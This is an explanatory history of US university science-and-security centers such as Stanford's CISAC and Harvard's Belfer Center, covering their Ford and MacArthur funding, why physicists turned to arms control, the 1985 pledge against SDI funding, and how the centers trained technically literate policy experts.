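# University science-and-security centers and the training of technically literate arms control experts

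## What the centers were and who paid for them

A science-and-security center is a university unit in which natural scientists or engineers study weapons policy, usually together with social scientists. The best-known centers in the United States, at Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Cornell and Princeton, date from the 1970s. Their members studied nuclear weapons and the agreements that might limit them, and trained people who could both analyze a weapon technically and argue for the policy that followed from the analysis. Four of the five centers got their early money from the Ford Foundation.

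### The subject

Arms control means agreed or unilateral limits on weapons, short of abolishing them, such as a treaty that caps each side's missile launchers. Disarmament means eliminating a class of weapons, as the convention banning biological weapons requires. People who favored one did not always favor the other, and supporters of arms control wanted it for different reasons. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, described the range of opinion in Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers the year to February 1977. Some people regard weapons as evil in themselves and grudgingly accept limits as a compromise on the way to general disarmament. Others hope that arms control will grow into a global law of nations. A more hard-headed group treats it as a branch of military policy, on the grounds that a bargain both sides can check is cheaper and more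 dependable than trying to outbuild an adversary.

Lederberg thought the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range nuclear forces, had at best pushed both sides into improving the quality of their weapons. At worst, they had set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the arsenals. He also passed on an objection from Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, that bargains between superpowers tend to freeze the existing distribution of power, so arms control may succeed at the expense of smaller states. Lederberg answered that in less stable times the great powers had simply taken what they wanted from the weak.

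Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and one of the founding theorists of arms control, saw its basic aim as strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. According to James Cameron of King's College London, Schelling thought by 1985 that the negotiations had lost sight of that aim since their best years in the early 1970s.

The technical side of arms control starts with fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and raising that share takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must be chemically separated from the spent fuel. For most would-be nuclear powers, fissile material is harder to get than a workable design, which is why much of arms control consists of counting and guarding it.

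A ballistic missile is a rocket whose engines burn for the first few minutes of flight, after which the warhead coasts to its target. The trip between the United States and Russia takes about half an hour. Ballistic missile defense systems are meant to destroy missiles or their warheads on the way. Such a defense could be dangerous, because a government that trusted it might be readier to strike first, and a rival that feared it might build more missiles to get through.

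Verification is the technical means of checking that a party keeps an agreement. Satellites photograph missile fields, seismometers pick up underground tests, and inspectors carry instruments into plants. Lederberg thought satellites were so important to confidence between the powers that he feared space weapons, which could attack them, would threaten arms control as a whole.

Governments classify much of the evidence that would settle arguments about these matters, including warhead designs, the details of missile tests and much of their satellite data. Only people with a security clearance may read it. When an official tells Congress that a new system works, or that a treaty would be impossible to verify, ordinary citizens cannot check the claim against the classified files. Scientists with clearances can, but they cannot publish the secret part of what they find. University scientists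 without clearances have to work from physics and public data, and are free to publish all their results.

### The worry about successors

*The Rise of Policy Institutes in the United States, 1943-1971* (Kuklick 2011) describes the earlier academic centers that emerged after the Second World War, where political scientists, sociologists and economists studied war. Physicists gained influence by advising the government instead. The generation that had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project used its standing to press for arms control, an effort that peaked with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. From 1960, a group of academic physicists known as Jason also spent their summers working on military problems for the government. Physicists and social scientists met at places such as the RAND Corporation, a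 research institute that began as an Air Force project, but few universities housed them together.

Private foundations were already funding arms control work. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog for specialists, reports that foundation grants supported campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests and the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain talked informally. The Ford Foundation paid for an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT faculty in the early 1960s. In 1964 it gave Harvard $12.5 million for international programs, which The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, called the largest single gift in the university's history. Of that, $5.5 million was for research, and Harvard's Center for International Affairs received a large part of it.

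Around 1970, the wartime scientists were getting older. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, had attended the first Pugwash meeting in 1957 and advised the Eisenhower administration on disarmament. His ally McGeorge Bundy had been Harvard's dean of arts and sciences and President Kennedy's national security adviser, and was president of the Ford Foundation from 1966 to 1979. Steven Miller, who spent much of his career at the Harvard center, wrote in his 2000 account of its early history that the two men feared the wartime generation of arms control experts would leave the scene without anyone to replace them. According to local lore, they came up with the idea of the university center over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Miller liked the story but would not vouch for it.

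McGeorge Bundy, the Ford Foundation's president, made the program a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's normal procedures. Ford approached a few universities on its own initiative and offered them large, long-term grants. In March 1973, after a panel of consultants had reported, Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Carl Kaysen, a former MIT professor and government adviser, recalled the sum in his 1998 obituary of Bundy.

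In its 1973 annual report, the Ford Foundation said its funding was meant to train and support scholars and scientists who could offer expert guidance on arms control, and to replenish the field's "intellectual capital". Henry Kissinger used the same phrase when he opened the Harvard program that year. *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, a Crimson article by Blinken, reports that Kissinger told the program's members "to rebuild the stock of intellectual capital on issues of international security", and added that he had exhausted it himself over the past decade. Ford was thus paying more to support people than to answer particular questions. The Harvard program supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year, 1973–74, and by the next it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four.

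Bundy was an odd patron for some of this work. As Kennedy's adviser, he had opposed informal contacts between American and Soviet scientists, but the Ford Foundation funded them when he was its president. He had also been a leading advocate of the war in Vietnam, and the founders of Stanford's center met at a campus teach-in during that war.

### Five centers, several starting dates

| University | Start | Founders and their fields | First major patron | Present name |
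|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Course 1970; center 1983 | John Lewis (political science), Wolfgang Panofsky (physics), John Barton (law) | Ford, 1973 | Center for International Security and Cooperation |
| Harvard | Program 1973; permanent center 1978 | Paul Doty (biochemistry) | Ford, 1973 | Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs |
| MIT | Program 1976 | Jack Ruina (electrical engineering), with George Rathjens and William Kaufmann (both professors of political science) | Ford, 1973 | Security Studies Program |
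| Cornell | Program 1970 | Franklin Long (chemistry) | Ford, 1973 | Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies |
| Princeton | 1974 | Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel (physics) | Not established | Program on Science and Global Security |

The centers' starting dates mark different kinds of events. CISAC, the Stanford center, traces itself to a course called "Arms Control and Disarmament" that its three founders first taught in 1970, though no center named CISAC existed until 1983. The MIT Security Studies Program's *History* traces the program to Kaufmann's teaching since the 1960s, seminars that Ruina and Rathjens ran across the institute in the mid-1970s, and Bundy's decision to endow university centers. Ruina, the program's first director, had earlier headed the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Harvard's program started in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and moved to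 the Kennedy School of Government in 1978. According to the Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997*, it was renamed for Robert and Renée Belfer when they gave it a new endowment. Among the American programs that Ford backed in 1973, only Cornell's had "peace" in its title, and its founders chose the word deliberately.

The centers' founders belonged to a small circle. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists Long, Ruina and Rathjens as members of the Harvard program's advisory committee in 1977–78, along with Schelling and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. Lewis had come to Stanford from Cornell. The founders could therefore easily exchange ideas, and Ford was funding a network of acquaintances as much as a set of competing institutions.

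### Who got what, and when

Kaysen recalled that Harvard received the first and largest grant from the 1973 money, and that Stanford, Cornell and MIT received "similar grants about the same time" and used them to create new centers. Blinken, writing in the Reagan years, also said that Ford's millions had established research groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT in the early 1970s. But the foundation's report for 1973 lists Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva as the recipients of the first grants under the program, and does not include Stanford.

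CISAC's chronology explains most of the gap. Ford gave Stanford a grant in 1973 to develop an arms control course and an accompanying textbook, then a five-year grant for training, research and outreach a year later. The interim report containing Lederberg's essay supports the later date. It is the third such report and covers March 1976 to February 1977, so if each covered a year, the five-year grant began around March 1974. That leaves the 1973 grant to account for, which Ford may have recorded separately or after its list closed. Either way, Stanford's main support came a year after Harvard's.

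Kaysen's memory is even less reliable on Cornell. Long had founded the Peace Studies Program there in 1970, and its first research project, on civilian casualties of the American air war in Indochina, was in print by 1972. Ford's money enlarged this existing program. The grants also differed in size. Cornell got $400,000 for five years, while Miller puts Harvard's share at $3 million, more than seven times as much. If both sums came from the $4.5 million, $1.1 million was left for MIT, Geneva and anyone else.

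The two figures in circulation for Harvard, $3 million and $4 million, refer to different gifts. Miller's $3 million is the start-up money of 1973. Ford promised the $4 million in 1977, and the Belfer Center's *1977-1978 Annual Report* describes it as the grant that made a permanent center possible on July 1, 1978, and that would, with other funds Harvard had raised, provide an endowment by 1980. Kendall, writing at the time in *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, reported that Ford had made "smaller annual grants since 1973" before the large one. He gave no total for those grants, so Miller is the only source for the $3 million, which is plausible as a sum paid out over several years.

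The best-supported account relies on Kaysen for the appropriation, Ford's annual report for the first recipients, and Stanford for its own dates. Ford issued its report in the year it made the payments, so the report deserves more trust than an obituary written 25 years later. The dates Stanford now gives are consistent with the paperwork it sent its donor.

Von Hippel, a theoretical particle physicist who had come from Stanford, and Feiveson, who had worked at the State Department on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, met in 1974 and started the Princeton program that year. Its aim was a world free of nuclear weapons, so it put disarmament first, while Harvard and Stanford emphasized arms control. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* credits the founders but names no initial funder. Neither Ford's list of first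 grants nor Kaysen's recollection includes Princeton. Ford's later endowments do not seem to have reached it either, since CISAC counts four endowed centers in 1978, and those were at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Cornell. These sources don't establish who first paid for the program, which could have been Ford through a separate grant, the university or another foundation.

### From grants to endowments

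A five-year grant pays for one or two cohorts of fellows and then runs out. By 1977 Ford was ready to make its centers permanent. Ira Jackson, an associate dean at the Kennedy School, told Kendall that the Harvard program would then no longer have to take on "job shop" contract studies for the government or live from one outside grant to the next. Freedom from government contracts was valuable to people who proposed to judge the government's weapons policy. Jackson also told The Harvard Crimson that the center would be the prototype for others at the school, the first of six.

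Ford's endowments elsewhere were smaller and came with conditions. In 1978 it offered Cornell $500,000, an eighth of Harvard's endowment, if the university added $250,000 and promised a yearly contribution on top of the endowment's income. Cornell later failed to keep that promise. Stanford also had to match its endowment, which took until 1983. Its Arms Control Program then became the Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). Sidney Drell, a physicist at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and Lewis were its first directors. The published histories of CISAC and the MIT program don't give the size of their endowments, so Ford's total spending on the American centers cannot be calculated. Its two gifts to Harvard alone come to about $7 million.

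### MacArthur and the peak of private money

By the time Stanford had its center, other foundations were starting to fund this work too. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave CISAC a grant in 1983 to bring in mid-career scientists to work on international security. The largest newcomer was the MacArthur Foundation of Chicago, which began a program on peace and international cooperation in 1984. Ruth Adams, the program's first director, had long edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans started, and had attended the first Pugwash meeting with Doty.

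Adams helped give out $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, according to Elaine Woo's 2005 obituary of her. That is $19 million a year, or about $200,000 per recipient. Prices in the late 1980s were more than two and a half times those of 1973, but even after adjusting for inflation, MacArthur's program gave out more in an average year than Ford's whole appropriation of March 1973.

Adams also distributed money differently from Ford, which had given a handful of universities large, long-term grants. She spread hers over institutions such as Harvard and Cornell and over individuals, including Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. She also funded anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars, who had rarely worked on security before. At Cornell, MacArthur paid for graduate fellowships, workshops, publications and occasional postdoctoral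 visitors for some 25 years. Private support for the field shrank after the Cold War. MacArthur returned with a $100 million nuclear program between 2015 and 2020, about $20 million a year, but by then a dollar bought roughly half what it had in Adams's day.

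## Why physicists took up arms control

Physicists built the atomic bomb, and many of them felt responsible for what governments did with it. This is the usual explanation for why so many physicists went into arms control, and it fits those who had worked on the bomb fairly well. It is a weaker explanation for the younger physicists the university centers needed to recruit, who had other reasons, such as anger at the Vietnam War.

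### The Franck Report and the scientists' movement

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power, oversaw research on separating plutonium at the Manhattan Project's Chicago branch. He had worked on Germany's poison gas in the First World War, and his friend Niels Bohr had criticized him for it. When Franck joined the American project in 1942, he did so on the condition that the highest levels of government would hear his views if the United States was ever in a position to use nuclear weapons first. His grandson Frank von Hippel, who co-founded the Princeton program, suspects that the gas work had made Franck more careful. *Citizen Scientist*, a series of interviews that von Hippel and Kurokawa published in 2019, records von Hippel's recollections.

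In the spring of 1945 Franck held the government to its promise and convened a group of Chicago scientists, who finished their report in June. Germany had surrendered, and the group expected Japan to follow soon, with or without the bomb. They worried more about what would come after the war, arguing that a surprise U.S. attack with the bomb would lead to a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to agree before anyone used it, and they recommended demonstrating it to international observers in an unpopulated area. According to *Ask a Scientist* (Negin 2023), they also warned that the United States would lose any chance of moral leadership on nuclear weapons if it dropped the bomb on civilians without warning.

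A government committee asked four senior project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration could affect Japan as much as the bombing of a city. They replied that they could not think of one that would, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Von Hippel thinks the idea had already failed when Churchill talked Roosevelt out of Bohr's similar proposal to approach Stalin. The physicist Leo Szilard gathered more than 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. Franck insisted on sending the petition through Army channels, and the Army never delivered it.

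The Franck Report became famous after the war because the arms race it predicted had begun. Its principal writer, Eugene Rabinowitch, became the founding editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1945, veterans of the bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) to lobby Congress. Bridger lists three aims of the scientists who organized politically in those years: a demonstration in place of an attack, sharing information about the bomb with the Allies, and international civilian control of nuclear energy. They achieved only part of the third aim. In 1946 Congress put American nuclear research under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but no international body took control. The FAS came under suspicion in the 1950s for favoring arms control and withdrew from activism until a new director revived the organization in 1970.

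The first Pugwash conference, held in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought Soviet scientists into the discussion. According to Bridger, the British physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later founded the Pugwash movement, was the only scientist at Los Alamos who objected to continuing with the bomb once the German threat had gone. Paul Doty was president of the FAS when he attended the 1957 conference, so Harvard's center had a direct link to the scientists' movement.

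### Guilt, patriotism and curiosity

Oppenheimer said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin," and Bridger finds talk of guilt and regret throughout the memoirs and interviews of his colleagues. She also finds a good deal of patriotism and curiosity. Victor Weisskopf, a refugee from Europe, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb and was grateful to the country that had taken him in. He secretly hoped that the technical problems would be impossible to solve, but his misgivings faded as he became absorbed in solving them. He later wrote with disappointment that he had not even thought of quitting when Germany surrendered.

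People who shared this experience drew opposite conclusions from it. Szilard moved into biology, but most of his colleagues stayed in physics. Edward Teller campaigned for the much more powerful hydrogen bomb and said he was "afraid of ignorance". Hans Bethe, who had led the theory group at Los Alamos, said he would have been happy to remain ignorant. He published strategic and moral arguments against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, then spent his summers helping to develop it after Truman decided to go ahead. Von Hippel, who later worked under Bethe at Cornell, says Bethe wanted to be on the inside. Glenn Seaborg had worked with Franck on the 1945 report, yet as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s he promoted plutonium as the fuel of the future. Guilt may have led some physicists to take up arms control, but it can't explain why others with the same past did not.

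Access to power also attracted physicists. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members pressed him for a ban on nuclear tests, and one of them, Jerome Wiesner, helped get the partial ban ratified under Kennedy. Bridger argues that physicists of this generation felt personally responsible for the bomb and trusted that they could limit the damage by persuading the people in charge, whom they did not deeply resent.

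That trust weakened under Presidents Johnson and Nixon. Richard Garwin, a member of the committee, publicly opposed Nixon's missile defense system and supersonic airliner, and told Congress that the committee's review of the airliner contradicted the administration. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, the same year the Ford Foundation made its first grants to the university centers. The two decisions had separate causes, but physicists lost their best way to advise the White House just as universities began to offer them a way to work on weapons policy from outside government.

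### Von Hippel leaves particle physics

Frank von Hippel's interest in arms control does not seem to have come from his family, although he was born in 1937 to an MIT physicist and named Franck Niels after the physicists James Franck and Niels Bohr. Franck never talked to him about the Manhattan Project, and his parents did not discuss politics with their children. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, von Hippel was a new postdoctoral researcher in Chicago. He was "completely oblivious" while people around him were petrified, and he worried more about his publications.

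His doubts about physics had started at Oxford, where he once dropped the subject for two weeks to study economics. He went back partly because he thought a famous physicist, like Bohr or his grandfather, could get people to listen on nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1960s he no longer expected to become famous. *A Scientist in the Public Square* (Cool 2021) quotes him as saying that perhaps one in a thousand physicists was making an important contribution to particle theory, "and I wasn't going to be that one person."

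Von Hippel was an assistant professor at Stanford from 1966 to 1969, when students were protesting against the war and the draft. Other junior professors elected him to the new faculty senate without asking him. When students occupied a campus laboratory that did secret research for the Army, the senate voted to ban such research. Von Hippel gives the students most of the credit for his change of career, saying that the radicals got everyone excited and the moderates found a way to turn the excitement into work.

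One of these moderates was Joel Primack, a graduate student of Sidney Drell, who was then advising Nixon on nuclear weapons. Primack asked Drell why the president's policy was so stupid if he was getting good advice. Drell answered that he couldn't discuss the advice because it was secret. Primack organized a student workshop on science advice, and von Hippel became one of its faculty advisers. The students proposed that scientists spend a year working for members of Congress, and in 1973 professional societies set up a fellowship program for this purpose. Von Hippel and Primack also studied advisory reports that had later become public and concluded that officials sometimes used science advisers to make political decisions look objective.

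While writing a book on the subject, von Hippel learned that young scientists at advocacy groups were already influencing policy by taking their analyses to the press, which meant he could do the same without being famous. In 1974 he helped organize a study of reactor safety for the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association. The Atomic Energy Commission had estimated that a certain large accident would cause about 300 cancer deaths. Von Hippel checked the estimate with a rough calculation and got a much larger radiation dose. He found that the commission had counted only the first day's exposure, assuming that everyone in the contaminated area would then leave. Most of the total dose came from small exposures to millions of people too far away to evacuate. When he included them, he got about 10,000 deaths.

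After a commission official warned that this result would embarrass the society, the study's chairman suggested that von Hippel publish it separately. Garwin offered to publish it with him, and the chairman relented. The study led to a one-year research post for von Hippel at Princeton. His family history may have made him receptive, but in his own account he gives more weight to student protest, his modest success in physics and timely help from a well-known colleague.

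### Vietnam and the job market

Vietnam influenced many physicists besides von Hippel. Bridger writes that many scientists saw the Manhattan Project as troubling work for a good cause, but thought similarly troubling work for the Vietnam War served a bad one. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, helped design an electronic barrier against infiltration from North Vietnam because he hoped it would reduce the fighting. He resigned quietly when military leaders used it in ways that increased the fighting. Younger scientists were more inclined to blame institutions, and they attacked their universities' defense contracts and the professors who advised the Pentagon, some of whom had been heroes of the previous war.

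The war also coincided with a poor job market. Federal research money leveled off and began to decline, and around 1970 technology firms near Boston laid off highly paid scientists, including some with doctorates from Harvard and MIT. Some of the unemployed told *Science* magazine that employers were replacing them with cheaper new graduates. All thirty people the magazine interviewed said they would not vote for Nixon, mostly because of cuts to defense and aerospace contracts rather than his foreign policy.

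The slump probably helped the new centers, since an unusual job is more attractive when ordinary ones are scarce. But the people interviewed wanted their old work back, and none of them is on record as having moved to arms control. Von Hippel had looked into openings at the University of California at Los Angeles and the University of Utah before he decided to leave particle physics, so he, at least, did not leave simply because he lacked options.

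Physicists who took up arms control in the 1980s turned away from their field's largest source of money, at a time when the job market favored weapons work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whom Bridger cites, estimated that 20 to 40 percent of American scientists and engineers worked on military projects in that decade. A young physicist at Livermore, one of the two main weapons design laboratories, told Gusterson that there were almost no jobs outside the "military-industrial complex".

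### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. Critics called it Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 the program's managers began recruiting university researchers and publicly described the response as overwhelming. Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a boycott of the program. Physics Today reported in July that David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, led the Cornell campaign, which began in May. John Kogut, a physics professor, was an organizer at Illinois.

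In the version of their pledge that the American Physical Society reproduces, the signers called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "ill conceived and dangerous." They said that researchers who joined it would lend their universities' names to a project "of dubious scientific validity" when its managers wanted those names to win over Congress. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same. They did not object to military money in general, and many normally accepted it.

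By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). A third of Harvard's physicists had signed, and several could not remember a similar outpouring since Vietnam. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reported that three-quarters had signed at Princeton. By May 1986 the organizers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* (1987) put the total at nearly 7,000, including almost 60 percent of the faculty at the top 20 physics departments.

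Signing the pledge was riskier for some scientists than for others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986), James Ionson, the program's chief scientist, said that most signers worked in fields it did not need. The program had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of that year and could pay for only a tenth of them. Signing still carried some risk, because a senior Pentagon official, Donald Hicks, had told senators that he did not want department money going to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories faced the greatest risk, since they rarely chose who paid for their work and a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. Their organizers wrote a letter to Congress instead.

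A petition is also weak evidence of what people who did not sign it think. *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (Physics Today, 1986) reports a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, paid for by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed SDI. The physicists thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, and 83 percent expected the Soviet Union to find effective countermeasures, but 77 percent favored basic laboratory research on it. Some of the program's critics also disliked the boycott. MIT's Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution" about putting pressure on colleagues.

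### Recruits born after the bomb

Gronlund and Wright, a graduate student and a postdoctoral researcher in 1985, were almost certainly born after Hiroshima. They had no part in building the bomb to feel guilty about, but they could still feel a duty to keep their profession from making matters worse, and the pledge appealed to that duty. Kogut said his overriding reason for the boycott was that SDI would increase the chance of nuclear war. But a sense of duty did not always lead to arms control. Many of the weapons scientists Gusterson interviewed at Livermore had opposed the Vietnam War and believed that their work prevented wars and saved lives.

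Gronlund, Wright, Edwin Lyman and Dan Fenstermacher all studied physics at Cornell in the 1980s and went into nuclear weapons policy. By 2019 Fenstermacher was at the State Department and the others were at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Von Hippel and Kurokawa attribute the students' choice to the tradition of social concern that Bethe had established in the department. This is a guess about other people's motives, though a reasonable one. If it is right, guilt influenced these students indirectly, through the example of Bethe, who had worked on the bomb.

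There is little first-hand testimony from this generation, and the clearest comes from students of public policy rather than physicists. Philipp Bleek, who graduated from Princeton in 1999, was studying market incentives in environmental policy when he took two classes with von Hippel. He says they changed the direction of his career, and he became a professor working on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Von Hippel had found "no beaten path" out of academic physics in the early 1970s, but by the 1980s a young physicist with similar doubts could apply to a center for a paid fellowship.

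## How Stanford and Harvard put physicists and political scientists together

In the mid-1980s, Stanford and Harvard both hoped to train arms control experts who could handle technical analysis as well as policy, but they organized their centers differently. Stanford's center had two directors, a scientist and a social scientist, and a fellowship that taught security policy to mid-career scientists. Harvard's had a single director, at first Paul Doty, and a larger group of fellows that had begun with graduate students and new PhDs.

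### Two directors at Stanford

The physicist Sidney Drell and the political scientist John Lewis ran CISAC together when it opened in 1983. The center made this arrangement a rule, with one co-director from the natural sciences or engineering and the other from the social sciences, because, according to CISAC's *Scott Sagan to Co-Lead Center for International Security and Cooperation*, the most pressing security problems require scholars from different disciplines. Sharing the leadership also gave Drell the same rank as Lewis, whereas a physicist at an institute run by political scientists can end up just checking their numbers.

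Much of the co-directors' work was choosing people. At the center's 25th anniversary party in 2009, several speakers explained how they had come to Stanford, usually through a friend or a phone call (transcript in CISAC 2009). William Perry, who had run his own company, was at the Pentagon around 1980 when President Carter asked him to lead the first American military delegation to China. He could find nobody in the Defense Department who knew modern China, so a State Department official sent him to Lewis, and they spent an evening talking about the country. After leaving the government, Perry dropped in to thank Lewis, who walked him down the hall and said, "This is your office." A few years later Perry succeeded Drell as the scientist co-director.

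Perry in turn telephoned Michael May, who had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, and May joined him in 1990. When Perry returned to Washington, May took over his course and co-directorship. By 2009 the scientist co-director was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, the other main weapons design laboratory. Recruiting this way was fast and brought in people of high standing, but it favored those the directors already knew from government and the laboratories.

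The directors also looked beyond their own two disciplines. After American bishops published statements on nuclear war in the 1980s, Drell and Lewis thought it would be useful to have someone at the center who understood them, and Robert Hamerton-Kelly joined to represent the churches.

### A science fellow's year

The Carnegie Corporation's 1983 grant allowed Stanford's center to pay scientists, called science fellows, to spend a year or more learning security policy. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* described the program in 1987, when it was three years old. Scientists had long been prominent in arms control debates but had few opportunities to study the subject properly in mid-career. Drell said the fellowships were meant to "restock the talent pool" with scientists who could serve as critics or consultants.

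The most famous recruit was Sally Ride, a physicist and the first American woman in space, who was leaving NASA and would start at Stanford that October. Benoit Morel, a 38-year-old French and Swiss particle theorist, was closer to the kind of person the program was meant for. He had accepted the paid fellowship while he considered his future, and by 1987 he had decided not to return to Europe and theoretical physics. Frank von Hippel, who had left the same field more than a decade earlier, had to make the change on his own.

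Spangenburg reported that about half of the science fellows changed careers, as Morel did. That is a high rate for so short a program, but the figure comes from the first three years and may describe only a handful of people. The fellows who went back to science may still have served the program's purpose, because Drell wanted consultants as well as critics, and consultants usually keep their scientific jobs.

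Arseny Berezin, a physicist from Leningrad, arrived in September 1989 and was probably the center's first Russian fellow. His memoir gives a lively account of a fellow's daily life, and David Holloway, a former co-director, read from it at the anniversary party. Lewis, who appears in the story, called Berezin a "good fiction writer," so Berezin may have embellished some details.

Berezin got a small office with a computer, a typewriter and two chairs. His hosts showed him how to use the coffee machine and then left him alone. He started reading a pile of journals from the center's library. After a week Lewis called him in and asked whether he had received bad news from home. He had not, but he looked so gloomy that his colleagues were too worried to work, and Lewis told him to smile.

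Nobody seems to have given Berezin a curriculum. Fellows learned by reading and by talking to people in nearby offices, which made the center's social life important. Lynn Eden, later the center's associate director for research, first visited Stanford while she was a fellow at Harvard's center. Ted Postol, a physicist then at Stanford, offered to arrange a group lunch and brought David Bernstein and Herbert Abrams, an eminent medical school professor. The lack of hierarchy surprised Eden, because at Harvard she had mixed only with other fellows. Lewis credited much of this atmosphere to Gerri Bowman, a staff member who organized picnics, ball games and skating parties. In 2009, Eden calculated that four people were doing Bowman's old job.

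Stanford's current fellowships are more formal. Applicants can be doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, junior faculty or professionals from fields such as law and the military. Fellows spend an academic year on research and writing, present their work at seminars and visit laboratories. Fundit's *CISAC Fellowship Program*, a copy of one of the center's calls for applications, also requires them to produce something directly useful to policy, such as a published article or a briefing for a government, and lists the Carnegie Corporation as a co-sponsor. Another call, Fundit's *CISAC Fellowships for International Security Studies*, also acknowledges the MacArthur and Stanton foundations.

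The closest successor to the old science fellowship is for people who already work at national laboratories. According to CISAC's *Fellowship for Early Career Scientists and Engineers at U.S. National Laboratories*, candidates must be within five years of their PhD, and their laboratory must be a corporate affiliate of the center. Fellows publish their results openly and then return to their laboratory with a network of contacts at Stanford. Rob Forrest, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, says the fellowship let him put his research in a broader policy context, though his testimonial comes from a recruitment page and is not impartial.

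This fellowship recruits scientists early in their careers and then returns them to their field, whereas the fellowships of the 1980s recruited scientists who were thinking of leaving. In Drell's terms, it is better suited to producing consultants than critics, because an employee of a weapons laboratory can't easily attack the weapons program in public.

Morel's generation had to come to Stanford to combine the two kinds of training, but some recent fellows arrived with both. Lindsay Rand, a CISAC fellow in 2023–24, had a background in physics and policy, had taught an undergraduate course on nuclear policy, and had worked at a security research center at Livermore.

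### Harvard's larger mixture

Doty founded the Harvard program because universities offered no arms control courses that could prepare future experts, according to the Belfer Center's *Our History*. He recruited people early in their careers and in larger numbers. The program grew from eleven fellows in its first year to 21 in its second, and by 1982 the center housed about two dozen scholars and professionals at a time, as Blinken reported.

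According to Steven Miller's history of the center, it had more than 400 research fellows in its first quarter century, or about 16 new ones a year. If two dozen places turned over at that rate, the average stay was about a year and a half. This estimate is rough because some of the people in residence may not have been research fellows. The Belfer Center claims more than 1,400 alumni in its first fifty years, including faculty, students and staff.

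Ford's endowment supported the center as a whole, and Harvard also attached fellows to particular projects. One of these fellows was Scott Sagan, who later became the social science co-director at Stanford. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Sagan 2026) lists a fellowship in 1983–84 with Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War Project, which he took up straight after a doctorate in political science. He then worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned to Harvard, and moved to Stanford in 1987. The fellowship was an early step in the career Sagan had trained for, whereas Morel used a fellowship to enter a second career.

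Doty wanted to train people "in the arts and science of international security" who would later hold leadership positions. The center ran seminars and an undergraduate course. According to Blinken, about 35 percent of all its research fellows had taken jobs in Washington by 1982, some on congressional staffs and others in executive departments such as Defense.

Harvard's center also published a quarterly journal, *International Security*. Miller, then its managing editor, said in 1982 that the journal made a special effort to print all sides of an issue. In 1985 the MacArthur Foundation, which gave very few of its awards to publications, gave the journal $150,000. The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*, which gets the journal's name wrong, reports that Ruth Adams of MacArthur called it "the most important in the field." Stephen Flanagan, the center's assistant director,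 said the grant would help maintain the journal's quality without draining the endowment.

Fellows could publish their year's research in the journal. Sagan published three articles there between 1985 and 1987, on nuclear alerts, the outbreak of the First World War, and the nuclear war plan that the military presented to President Kennedy. Someone trained in history or political science could write all three, although the articles on alerts and the war plan also required some knowledge of how nuclear forces operate.

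Harvard later housed the more technical side of its work in the Project on Managing the Atom, which deals with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. MacArthur funded the project under a program it launched in 2002 to strengthen scientific and technical advice on security policy. Its grants to the project totaled about $20.4 million between 1987 and 2021. In 2022 MacArthur chose the project to host a research network on rethinking nuclear deterrence.

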